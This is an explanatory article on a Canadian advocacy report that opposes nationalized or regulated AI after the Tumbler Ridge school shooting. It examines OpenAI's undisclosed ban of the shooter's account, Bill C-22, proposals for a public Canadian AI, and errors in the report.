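# The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' report against government-controlled AI in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

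## The shooting, the banned ChatGPT account and the report that followed

*The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report that the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group in Calgary, released on 5 May 2026. In it, the journalist Nigel Hannaford argues against responding to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by putting artificial intelligence (AI) under state ownership or making AI companies report worrying conversations to the police. He also opposes Bill C-22, a federal bill on police access to digital data. The shooting led to a debate about AI because the shooter had used ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, which had closed her account over violent content eight months before the shooting and had not told the police.

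### The attack and the banned account

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in northeastern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old resident, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, which she had once attended, and killed six more people and herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that polices the town, received the first report from the school at about 1:20 p.m. and cancelled its public alert at 5:45 p.m., according to the RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026).

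Two days later the RCMP (2026) published the names of the dead. Those killed at the school were Abel Mwansa, Zoey Benoit, Ticaria Lampert and Kylie Smith, all 12; Ezekiel Schofield, 13; and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old education assistant. Those killed at the house were Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and Emmett Jacobs, 11. Another 27 people were injured. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived with permanent brain damage, and her family later sued OpenAI. Police have not announced a motive. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he had encouraged the attack online.

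Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's explanation of the ban in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referring a user to police.

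The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first public account of OpenAI's review, drawing on people familiar with the matter. About a dozen employees debated what to do about the chats, which described scenarios of gun violence. Some saw them as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

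The Journal's story appeared on 20 February, ten days after the attack. The same day, the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the shootings, in a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station. An RCMP spokesman called the Journal's headline "somewhat misleading" because the alarm it described was raised only within the company. Outlets abroad reported OpenAI's confirmation of the ban that evening, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is time-stamped 00:30 Universal Time on 21 February. Police knew before the public did, because OpenAI had first contacted them two days after the attack, according to Mother Jones, which credits the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

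The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who sign up again had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. When Mother Jones reviewed the case in April, nobody outside the investigation knew what the shooter had used it for.

Who made the decision in June 2025, and why, is now before the courts. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes complaints that Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs filed in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigations team judged the conversations "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. The allegations are so far unproven, but if they are true, O'Leary's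 letter leaves out the most important step. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that a single phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologized to the town in April in a letter to its local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

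Most of the litigation came after Hannaford had finished writing, but he had seen the political reaction of February and March. A newspaper column had called for a public Canadian AI, and federal ministers and British Columbia's premier had talked about a reporting duty, a legal obligation on AI companies to tell police about users who appear dangerous.

### The Justice Centre and its president

The lawyer John Carpay founded the Justice Centre in 2010 and is still its president. In its press release for the report, *New report warns against government-controlled Artificial Intelligence in Canada*, the group calls itself the country's leading civil liberties organization. It also says that it funds lawyers across Canada and relies entirely on voluntary donations. It is a registered charity, so donors get tax receipts. It is libertarian on state power and conservative on social questions.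 Donations rose when it opposed public health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it took in about $6.5 million in 2021.

Its best-known cases follow from that outlook. It acted for churches that challenged Manitoba's pandemic restrictions. In 2018 it intervened at the Supreme Court of Canada in support of Trinity Western University, an evangelical school that wanted to open a law school while holding students to a code of sexual conduct, and the university lost. In early 2022 it gave legal support to the Freedom Convoy, the protest against pandemic rules that blocked central Ottawa. It also helped fund a challenge to the prime minister's 2025 suspension of Parliament. That challenge failed too, and an appeal was under way when *Alberta law society disbars Calgary lawyers who had Manitoba judge followed* (Ebner, 2025) described the case.

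Hannaford cites the freezing of bank accounts four years earlier, after people donated to the convoy, as evidence that governments misuse their powers. He calls the convoy "a peaceful protest" and does not mention that his publisher was on the protesters' side.

The Justice Centre campaigns against surveillance, but in 2021 Carpay had a private investigator follow Glenn Joyal, a senior Manitoba judge who was hearing the churches' case. Manitoba's law society barred Carpay from practising there in 2023, and he acknowledged that he had breached his professional obligations. Prosecutors stayed the criminal charges against him that October, as the Justice Centre points out in its *Statement on Law Society of Alberta proceedings against John Carpay*. On 2 September 2025, the Law Society of Alberta disbarred him for failing to meet his responsibilities "honourably and with integrity" (*Disbarment*,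 2025). Global News reported in *Alberta lawyers disbarred over Manitoba judge surveillance, hiding evidence* (2025) that a second lawyer lost his licence with him.

The Justice Centre's *Statement on decision of the Law Society of Alberta* calls the disbarment "a vindictive abuse of process" because Alberta had already handed the matter to Manitoba. The Centre maintains that the surveillance served the public purpose of finding out whether judges and politicians were obeying the pandemic rules themselves. The dispute does not affect whether the report's arguments are sound.

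### The report

Hannaford is a former opinion editor of the *Western Standard*, a conservative news outlet in Calgary. His report is advocacy and contains no original research. Hannaford (2026) draws on press coverage, four Supreme Court decisions on privacy, the text of Bill C-22, commentary by the law professor Michael Geist and one survey of American writers. The argument takes up 14 of the report's 22 pages, and most of the rest is bibliography.

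Hannaford begins with the shooting and the banned account, then describes the call for a nationalized AI and the threats of regulation. He briefly considers whether either measure would have prevented the attack. In the longest part, on constitutional rights, he predicts that a government in charge of an AI system would use it for its own political purposes and gain access to private conversations. He thinks people who knew this would stop asking certain questions, as some American writers reported doing after the 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. He ends with Bill C-22. He concedes that nobody has presented the bill as a way to prevent mass shootings, but he sees in it the same drift toward state access to personal data.

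The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is the part of the constitution that protects individual rights against governments, and courts can strike down laws that limit those rights without good justification. A warrant is permission from a judge or justice of the peace to carry out a search. Police normally have to get one beforehand by giving sworn reasons. To become law, a bill such as C-22 must go through three readings and a committee study in the House of Commons, then the same stages in the Senate, and receive royal assent from the governor general. The government introduced C-22 on 12 March 2026, and it was before a House committee when Hannaford wrote.

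### Errors and omissions in its account of the shooting

In the first sentence of the executive summary, the part of the document that most people will read, Hannaford wrongly describes Tumbler Ridge as "the deadliest mass shooting in Canada since 1989". In April 2020 a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people over two days, nearly three times the toll in Tumbler Ridge. Two pages later Hannaford correctly writes "deadliest school shooting" instead, the earlier case being the murder of 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal in December 1989. The mistake is probably a slip, because Hannaford wants readers to treat the attack as an isolated event that does not justify sweeping new laws and had nothing to gain by making it sound bigger.

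Hannaford's account of the ban is accurate but leaves out facts that were public by May. The summary attributes the decision not to call the police to "OpenAI employees", and Hannaford mentions that staff discussed the chats but not that they disagreed. The Journal had reported more than two months earlier that some employees wanted to call and that their leaders overrode them. He also omits the shooter's second account, which O'Leary had disclosed in February. This omission is more serious, because he later relies on the claim that "a full eight months" separated the shooter's use of ChatGPT from the attack. Eight months is the time between the ban and the attack, and the date she last used the second account is not public.

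The referencing is careless in places. One footnote attributes the lawsuit against OpenAI to the shooter's family, although Hannaford correctly attributes it to Maya Gebala's family in the main text. Another cites a September 2025 press release for a government announcement made in April 2026. These errors do not affect the argument, but they are a reason to check the original documents for details.

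### Recommendations, and a concession

Hannaford ends the report with three recommendations to Parliament. It should resist calls to "nationalize or centrally control AI systems". It should reject Bill C-22, particularly its provisions on compelled access and on keeping metadata (records of when, where and with whom people communicate). It should also keep strong warrant requirements for all state access to personal data, and limit that access to "serious, imminent, and credible threats". The Justice Centre's press release lists five recommendations. The two extra ones, to adopt "narrowly tailored safeguards" and to protect freedom of thought and inquiry, restate themes from the body of the report and include no specific measures.

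Police in Canada can already get a court order for someone's data in an ordinary fraud investigation, where nobody is in imminent danger. Taken literally, Hannaford's third recommendation would end that. He may not intend this, since elsewhere he writes only of maintaining "a high standard" for warrants and making the process fast enough to work. His wording is also very close to the test OpenAI applied in June 2025 when it decided to stay silent, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI was deciding whether to volunteer information, while Hannaford is writing about when the state may demand it. But readers who think OpenAI's threshold was too high will want to know why the state should have to meet a similar one, and Hannaford does not explain this.

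Near the end he concedes that AI companies do not have "clean hands" either. Their systems can infer sensitive facts that users never disclosed, and he writes that this "may justify carefully tailored government regulation". Yet his summary treats nationalization and regulation alike as forms of government control, and warns that either would come at a very high cost. The two passages are consistent if he mainly objects to rules that send conversations to the police, and would accept rules that limit what companies collect. He never quite states that position, though, and none of his three recommendations deals with data collection by companies.

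## The call for a public Canadian AI, and whether government control would make it accountable

In his first recommendation to Parliament, Hannaford uses the word "nationalize", which can mean several things. A government can take over private companies, as British Columbia did in 1961 with the electric utility that became part of BC Hydro. It can reserve a business for itself, as Canada has long reserved ordinary letter mail for Canada Post. It can run a public service in competition with private ones, like the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Or it can own infrastructure that others use for their own purposes, like a highway.

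Under a takeover, the state would own an AI company such as OpenAI. A monopoly, which nobody Hannaford cites has proposed, would leave Canadians with a government chatbot and no lawful alternative. Public AI, meaning a model that public institutions build and run, would be one more choice beside ChatGPT and its rivals. State-owned computing capacity would give researchers and companies a large computer on which to run their own models. A government that wanted to shape what citizens read and ask would have the most power under a monopoly and the least if it owned only the computer.

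In his summary, Hannaford warns against "government control (nationalization or regulation) of private AI companies", which sounds like a takeover. But in the body of the report, he describes "government-funded AI models overseen by public institutions" and writes that AI would be to information technology what the CBC is to broadcasting. The CBC shares its market with private broadcasters, so his comparison describes public AI operating alongside private companies.

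### The essay in the Globe and Mail

Hannaford is answering a column by two Americans, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The Globe and Mail published it in March 2026, and Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, carries the text as *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*. Editors often write newspaper headlines, but Schneier also used the word "nationalized" in his blog post *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026). Hannaford therefore had good reason to call the proposal nationalization, although Sanders and Schneier go on to ask for something milder.

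Ottawa is spending $2 billion over five years on its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which aims to expand computing capacity in Canada and under Canadian control. Sanders and Schneier first ask whether Canadians will keep the value of that investment or whether it will pass to American technology companies. OpenAI was lobbying for a share under a program called "OpenAI for Countries", and its top lobbyist in the region had met Evan Solomon, the AI minister.

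Sanders and Schneier then argue that OpenAI has forfeited Canada's trust, first by overruling the employees who wanted to alert police and then by keeping quiet after the attack. An OpenAI representative met the British Columbia government without mentioning the account, and the company went to the police only after that meeting. From this they generalize that AI reflects the interests of whoever steers its development, and that corporations steer it for profit. One company's silence is weak evidence about the whole industry, and weaker still about Canadian companies, which they dismiss in a single sentence as "for-profit enterprises" whose interests may not match the collective good.

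Their argument about dependence on the United States is stronger, and it would hold even if the shooting had never happened. The biggest AI companies are all American, subject to American law and, in the authors' words, "increasingly bowing to" President Donald Trump. OpenAI describes its program for other countries as coordinated with the US government. If it built data centres in Canada, Americans would still control the company. Hannaford mentions the complaint that AI companies are concentrated abroad, but he never answers it.

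They propose "a wholly Canadian public AI" as the remedy. Universities and public agencies would build and operate it to sort radiology scans by urgency, tutor children on provincial curriculums, match job seekers to government programs, and plan transit schedules. They write that Canada already has the research institutes and that the compute strategy could supply the funding. They do not suggest that Canada buy or seize any company or stop Canadians from using private chatbots.

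### Apertus, the Swiss model

Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus as evidence that a country can do this. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and the Swiss federal government helped pay for it. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numerical values a language model adjusts as it learns from text. Sanders and Schneier estimate that this is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest corporate models, which can only be a rough guess because the leading companies do not publish their models' sizes. In *After Tumbler Ridge, a Different Model*, the Canadian broadcaster Paul Karwatsky adds that the developers trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages.

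The Swiss team trained the model on existing scientific computers powered by hydropower. Sanders and Schneier say the team used no pirated books or poorly paid labour abroad. Anyone can download the model for free and build on it, and data centres in Switzerland, Australia, Germany and Singapore run it for users.

Sanders and Schneier estimate that Apertus performs about a year or two behind the major corporate models, which they call "more than adequate" for most uses. They give no test results for this, and some of the uses they have in mind are demanding. A hospital that relies on AI to flag early cancers will want the most accurate system available. The lag also grows unless someone keeps paying for new versions, because the companies release better models every few months. Still, Apertus shows that public institutions in a country smaller than Canada can build a working model for a tiny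 fraction of what the companies spend. Sanders and Schneier do not address whether many Canadians would choose such a model over ChatGPT.

Neither side discusses the fact that people can download an open model like the Swiss Apertus and run it on their own machines, where its makers cannot see the conversations. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a Canadian version this way, its makers could not have reported her to anyone. Only the operator of a hosted chatbot, public or private, can notice a dangerous user.

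### A later proposal to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders did propose a government takeover, but for the United States. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that if investors give up on OpenAI and on Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the US government should turn both into public agencies. Schneier and Sanders think the leading AI companies may never make lasting profits, because their models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while competitors, many of them Chinese, give away models that are only slightly worse.

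They would split each company in two. The research side would work like a national laboratory under the oversight of Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. Staff who objected could move to "any remaining private labs", so even this plan would not create a state monopoly. The condition for the plan has not been met either. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, its sales were growing rapidly.

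The Guardian published this essay more than three months after Hannaford's report. The essay gives some support to his suspicion that the two writers are comfortable with full state ownership. But it concerns American companies that Canada has no power to take over, and it does not change what the two writers had asked Canada to do in March.

### Other Canadians who want a national AI

A fully public model has little support within Canada. *Why Canada needs its own Artificial Intelligence*, David Charbonneau's column on a news site in Kamloops, British Columbia, also starts from Tumbler Ridge and argues that big technology companies put their own interests ahead of public safety. Several of his examples follow Sanders and Schneier's almost word for word. Unlike them, he concludes that although Canada could have built a completely public model, it has "a lot of catching up to do", and a partnership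 between government and private companies is the fastest route. He would be content with a modest model from Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments.

The left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) would be a natural supporter of a public Canadian AI, but its leader, Avi Lewis, has mostly demanded restraint on AI. He campaigned for the leadership on a plan for new public corporations. In Avi Lewis for NDP Leader's *Public Options to Stop Price Gouging*, he recalls that Canada has owned an airline, a railway and an energy company, and he promises public alternatives that would make essentials such as housing, food and communications cheaper. In a statement from the NDP (2026) on 12 May, he objected to "massive corporate AI data centres" and asked for real oversight and regulation. He also pointed out that Telus, a Canadian-owned telecommunications company, had moved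 14 petabytes of Canadian data onto Google's servers, so Canadian ownership had not kept the data from an American company. When the government published its AI strategy in June, Lewis complained in another statement from the NDP (2026) that it contained too much hype and too few guardrails.

### Whether the essay asks for an AI that reports its users

Hannaford writes that Sanders and Schneier want a government that can program how Canadians use AI. He says that if private companies cannot be trusted to report alarming chats, Sanders and Schneier's answer is a state-controlled platform that cannot "fall asleep at its post". He puts the phrase in quotation marks, but it does not appear in their essay.

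The essay has two passages on the subject. In one, Sanders and Schneier allow that "maybe there is a discussion to be had about users' privacy" before criticizing OpenAI for keeping quiet after the attack. In the other, they list decisions the public should have a say in, such as how to treat copyrighted works, how to license AI for policing or medicine, and "how to handle a situation such as that of the Tumbler Ridge shooter". They want a democratic process to settle when an AI provider should call the police, but they do not say when that should be.

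Hannaford's reading still has some support. Sanders and Schneier use OpenAI's failure to call the police as a reason to distrust it, which makes little sense unless they think the company should have called. They also set no limits on what a democratic majority could decide, and after a massacre voters might well choose a public chatbot that readily reports people. Hannaford could fairly have written that their plan permits such a system, but he wrote that it is "precisely the kind of programmability" they call for.

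### What Ottawa is building

Hannaford also claims that the federal government's current plans appear "to check all the boxes" for Sanders and Schneier, including "a state-owned AI model or models". He relies on a press release of 15 April, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). In it, the government invites applications to build a supercomputer and calls the result "Canadian-owned infrastructure", which Hannaford takes to mean "government-owned".

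The program's rules do not support that reading. The Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* is open only to non-profit organizations, universities and colleges, and groups led by one of these. The winner will get about $890 million over seven fiscal years. Officials told applicants in a May presentation, the Government of Canada's *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026), that they expected to choose a single recipient in the fall to design, build and operate the system. Most Canadian universities are public institutions, so "publicly owned" might turn out to be a fair description, but the federal government will not run the system. More importantly, the program funds a supercomputer, not an AI model, and researchers and companies will use it for their own projects.

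Hannaford also cites as evidence the $700 million that Ottawa is spending on computing infrastructure. When the government announced its compute strategy in December 2024, it set aside that amount to draw private investment into Canadian data centres. Sanders and Schneier want nearly the opposite. Their essay ends by asking Ottawa to stop viewing the strategy "as an opportunity to attract private capital" and to pay for an open public model instead, which implies that they didn't think the government was already doing what they wanted.

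Hannaford is right that the supercomputer makes a public model more likely. Apertus came from universities with access to a national supercomputing centre, and Canadian universities will soon have a comparable machine. Someone would still have to decide to build a model and pay to train it and keep it up to date.

Prime Minister Mark Carney had a chance to make that decision a month after Hannaford's report, when he launched a national AI strategy called AI for All on 4 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) runs to 50 pages and contains no plan for a state-built model. The government promises to have the public supercomputer by 2031. It will put $700 million, separate from the sum Hannaford cites, into helping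 smaller companies pay for computing, and set up a $500 million fund that can buy shares in AI companies. It expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the capacity Canadian businesses will need by 2030.

The strategy has a section on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular jobs. The government wants to keep "homegrown" models in Canada and help their makers sell them abroad. It names Cohere and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. The strategy's closest equivalent to Apertus is a promise to work with other countries on open-source AI "in the public interest". That work might one day produce a public model, but the promise doesn't commit Canada to anything specific.

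Ottawa's largest step since then has been to buy into a private company. On 29 October, Carney's office announced in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (2026) that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares. It called this "a commercial investment", made alongside private investors including the chipmaker NVIDIA, the telecommunications company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. Trinh (2026) reports in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* that Cohere was worth $36 billion. At that price, the full sum would buy between 4 and 5 percent of the company, far less than a takeover would require.

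In exchange, Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, spend $1.7 billion on computing in Canada, keep its headquarters in the country, invest in research partnerships and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body. None of these published conditions concerns what its models may tell people. Cohere also focuses less on consumer products than OpenAI does, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026), so few Canadians are likely to confide in it the way they do in ChatGPT. As both a shareholder and a large customer, the government could still pressure the company informally, and Canadians might never find out. Hannaford's worry about influence therefore applies to this deal, even though his term for it doesn't fit.

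The government has also put more money into computing. It announced that Canada would join a European supercomputer program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). In November it pledged 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, measured by how much electricity the data centres can draw. Canadian technology companies welcomed the pledge, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026).

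Ottawa has moved part of the way toward Sanders and Schneier's position on dependence on American companies. Its AI Compute Access Fund, now worth $1 billion, helps Canadian companies pay for computing power. In the fund's first phase, a company got the same 67 percent subsidy whether it used a Canadian-owned provider or the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that under new rules the subsidy is up to 80 percent for using a provider that Canadians own, operate and govern, and up to 50 percent for using a foreign subsidiary. The new rates reflect Sanders and Schneier's view that a data centre's location matters less than who controls the company. But all of these providers can be private businesses, and the subsidy for using an American one is still large.

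### Would a public AI answer to voters?

Sanders and Schneier's argument about accountability has two main premises. The first is that companies make important decisions about AI in secret. OpenAI's handling of the shooter's account supports this, and Hannaford does not dispute it. The second is that public agencies would do better because voters and politicians could oversee them. They write that public AI "developed by transparent, accountable agencies" would bring these systems under democratic control. Hannaford calls this "an unsubstantiated assumption", and he is right that they do not defend it. They describe the agencies as transparent and accountable from the start, which assumes what they need to show.

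Hannaford then overstates what they need to show when he writes that they must believe governments are "inherently more transparent, more accountable, and more competent" than companies. They need to show only that Canadians would have better means of finding out about a public agency's decisions and changing them. That claim has some support. The Charter binds governments but not private companies. Anyone in Canada can request federal records under the Access to Information Act, and the auditor general and parliamentary committees can examine public programs. Canadians could not use any of these tools against OpenAI in June 2025.

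Such tools work worst on police and security agencies, which can withhold many of their records, and this is the area that most worries Hannaford. He cites three recent federal bills, C-2, C-8 and C-22, as attempts to let the state demand users' data and keep the demands secret from the people affected. Someone who trusts the government to run an open tutoring program could reasonably doubt that it would disclose how often it looked at what users typed.

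Hannaford expects abuse mainly because of political influence. He writes that a nationalized or heavily regulated AI would be subject to the "biases and ambitions" of the government in charge. His examples are the regulation of streaming services, the disappearance of news from Facebook, and the freezing of protesters' bank accounts.

#### Streaming

The Online Streaming Act of 2023 gave the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates broadcasting, power over services such as Netflix and Spotify. The CRTC can require them to support Canadian programs and make those programs easier to find. Hannaford writes that this lets the CRTC influence algorithms. He is largely right, because a service that has to promote Canadian shows will need to change its recommendations, although the Act bars the CRTC from ordering a service to use a particular algorithm.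 He is less accurate when he writes that "the federal government" decides what counts as Canadian. The CRTC decides this, under general directions from cabinet, and it looks mainly at the nationality of the people who make a program, not at whether the program attacks or praises the government.

The Act shows that Canadian politicians are willing to steer audiences for cultural reasons, and they already have similar hopes for AI. In its June strategy, the Government of Canada wrote that Canadian AI "must support, reflect, and project Canadian culture". On that basis, a minister could want a public chatbot to recommend Canadian novels or describe Canada's history in a particular way. That would be influence over content, and some Canadians would object, but it would be much less serious than a chatbot that favours the governing party. The streaming law is not evidence that a government would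 try to build one.

#### News on Facebook and Instagram

The Online News Act, also from 2023, requires the largest internet platforms to negotiate payments to news organizations whose work they carry. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked news for its Canadian users to avoid paying. Google continued to carry news and agreed to pay $100 million a year. Hannaford writes that Meta blocks news "thanks to" the Act, which is true in the sense that Meta probably would not have blocked it otherwise.

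This is a good example of a badly designed law. Legislators wanted to help journalism, but millions of people lost a common way of reading it. An AI law could backfire in the same way if companies responded by withdrawing their products from Canada. But a private company removed all the news stories for commercial reasons, and voters had no say in it. The government did not want the news to disappear and did not choose which stories Canadians could see. Sanders and Schneier could use the same episode to argue that Canadians should not depend on American platforms.

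#### The frozen bank accounts

The freezing of bank accounts is Hannaford's most serious example, because the government did use its powers against political opponents. On 14 February 2022, with the Freedom Convoy blocking central Ottawa, the federal cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. An order that followed required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the blockades without court approval. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly $8 million.

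Hannaford attributes the freezes to donations. The order was broad enough to cover people who sent money to the blockades after it took effect, and it required crowdfunding sites to report to the federal agency that tracks money laundering. But the RCMP said at the time that it had given banks the names of people involved in the protest, not a list of donors. Most people whose accounts were frozen had taken part in the blockades or helped organize them.

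The courts have sided with the government's critics. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the cabinet had acted unreasonably in invoking the Emergencies Act, because the situation did not meet the Act's definition of a national emergency. It also held that the financial order violated section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure, and that the ban on protests violated freedom of expression. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling early in 2026. But Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry that the Act requires, had reluctantly concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the legal threshold.

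Hannaford lists an article about the appeal ruling in his bibliography but does not mention either judgment in his text. They would have helped him, since a court's finding that the government broke the law is much better evidence of abuse than his remark that government "is not always a force for good". They also complicate his argument. The protesters' supporters won because the Charter applies to the state. If a bank or an AI company cuts off a customer on its own initiative, the customer cannot bring a Charter case. But the banks unfroze the accounts within days, and the first ruling took almost two years. A court can declare that a government misused an AI system, but probably long after the harm is done.

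Two of the three examples concern rules for private companies, and in the third the government acted through private banks. None involves a state-owned information service. They show that a government can exert considerable control over companies it doesn't own, so they are better arguments against regulation and emergency powers than against public AI. Private ownership of the banks did not protect the account holders, and Sanders and Schneier think private ownership is failing to protect American AI companies from pressure by the US president. Canadians who avoid a public model for fear of political bias may end up with one that a foreign government can influence and that Canadian voters have no say over.

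#### Independence from ministers

The closest Canadian precedent for a public AI is the CBC, which Hannaford mentions but does not discuss further. The CBC operates at arm's length from the government, which means that the government funds it but ministers may not direct its work. The Broadcasting Act guarantees its journalistic independence. However, the cabinet appoints its president and board, and Parliament votes on its funding every year. In the 2025 election, the Conservatives promised to end funding for its English-language services. The CBC therefore has reason to worry about offending politicians even if they never interfere directly, and a public AI agency would face the same pressure.

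Bias would also be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a broadcaster. Everyone who watches the evening news sees the same program and can complain about it, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different answer in private. If an agency openly released its model, as the Swiss did, along with the training data and any standing instructions, outsiders could check for bias by asking it thousands of political questions and publishing the results. They could also modify the model and offer their own version. Few of these checks are possible with a closed model, whether a company or a government owns it.

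Ottawa has not yet had to design such protections, because it is not building a model. For the supercomputer, it requires that Canadian institutions make the decisions and that applicants guard against foreign interference, foreign laws and dependence on foreign suppliers. These safeguards are aimed at other countries and would not stop a federal minister from pressuring the university that runs the supercomputer.

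Independence also weakens the "political oversight" of AI that Sanders and Schneier want, because the better an agency is protected from politicians, the less voters can change what it does. Canada handles this problem elsewhere by having Parliament set general rules in public, while an independent body applies them to individual cases and the courts hear complaints. A public AI agency could work the same way. Parliament would decide when the agency must call the police about a user, and ministers would have no say in individual cases. Sanders and Schneier do not describe such a division of powers, and without one Hannaford's objection still applies.

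## Whether nationalization or regulation could have prevented the attack

Hannaford doubts that nationalizing or regulating AI would have prevented the shooting. In the single paragraph he gives to the question, he points out that "a full eight months" separated the shooter's use of ChatGPT from the attack and that police already knew her. He writes that they had removed firearms from her home in 2024 and returned them less than a month before the shooting. He then asks whether "a state-controlled or heavily regulated AI sector" would have made a difference, and he plainly expects readers to answer no.

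Hannaford doesn't explain his reasoning. The eight months suggest that a warning from OpenAI would have been out of date by February. The guns suggest that police had already misjudged warnings of their own, so another would not have helped. But Hannaford has some of the facts wrong, and others could equally support the opposite conclusion.

### The eight months

Hannaford counts from the June 2025 ban and ignores the shooter's second account. In November, Mother Jones described exchanges from September 2025, which Owen (2026) summarized for The Canadian Press in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*. If the magazine's report is accurate, the shooter was still using ChatGPT five months before the attack, and possibly later.

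An eight-month gap would not have proved his point anyway, because police who learn of a threat that far ahead have time to interview people, check for weapons and consult doctors. By contrast, the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University was using ChatGPT about three minutes before the shooting began, according to Mother Jones. No report based on those messages could have reached anyone in time. The eight-month gap does weaken the argument that the danger was imminent in June 2025, and imminence was part of OpenAI's test for calling the police.

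### The returned firearms

The RCMP confirmed soon after the attack that officers had once seized guns from the family home. According to Global News, officials said this happened "a couple of years ago" and that the guns were returned "at a later point in time", after a successful court petition. Hannaford's more precise timing for the return, less than a month before the shooting, comes from a Globe and Mail story of 13 February.

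That same day Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said police had never seized either of the two guns they believed the shooter had used, one at the house and one at the school. Voiceonline (2026), a British Columbia news site, and the Western Standard, Hannaford's former outlet, carried a written RCMP update that repeated this and added that the origin of the main gun from the school was unknown. Police also recovered a second gun at the school and were still tracing its owner, so their statements do not quite rule out that the shooter had a returned gun with her.

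Hannaford never claims that the returned guns were used in the attack, but he leaves out the RCMP's statement, and most readers will assume that they were. The Justice Centre's president, John Carpay, made the claim outright in an Epoch Times opinion article, *Why Nationalized AI Would Be a Disaster for Privacy Rights*, writing that the police, not OpenAI, "provided the shooter with firearms". The RCMP's statements contradict him about the two guns that police believe she used. There is also no sign that police handed any guns to her personally. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV that people have a legal right to apply for the return of confiscated guns. The shooter was about 16 when police took the guns they later returned, so the applicant was probably an adult.

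The return of the guns counts against Hannaford's argument. If his timing is right, the guns went back to the house about seven months after OpenAI closed the account. If OpenAI had referred the account to the police, the RCMP would have had the referral by then and could have used it to oppose the petition or, if the court had already ruled, to ask for a new order.

### What police already knew

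Hannaford is right that police knew the shooter. Officers had gone to the home several times over the previous few years, McDonald said, according to CTV News. Mother Jones reported that they went there in 2023 after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. She had also been suicidal, had been hospitalized involuntarily, and had dropped out of school several years before the attack. The magazine concluded that it is hard to know whether a report to police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, and that the chats were far from the first warning sign.

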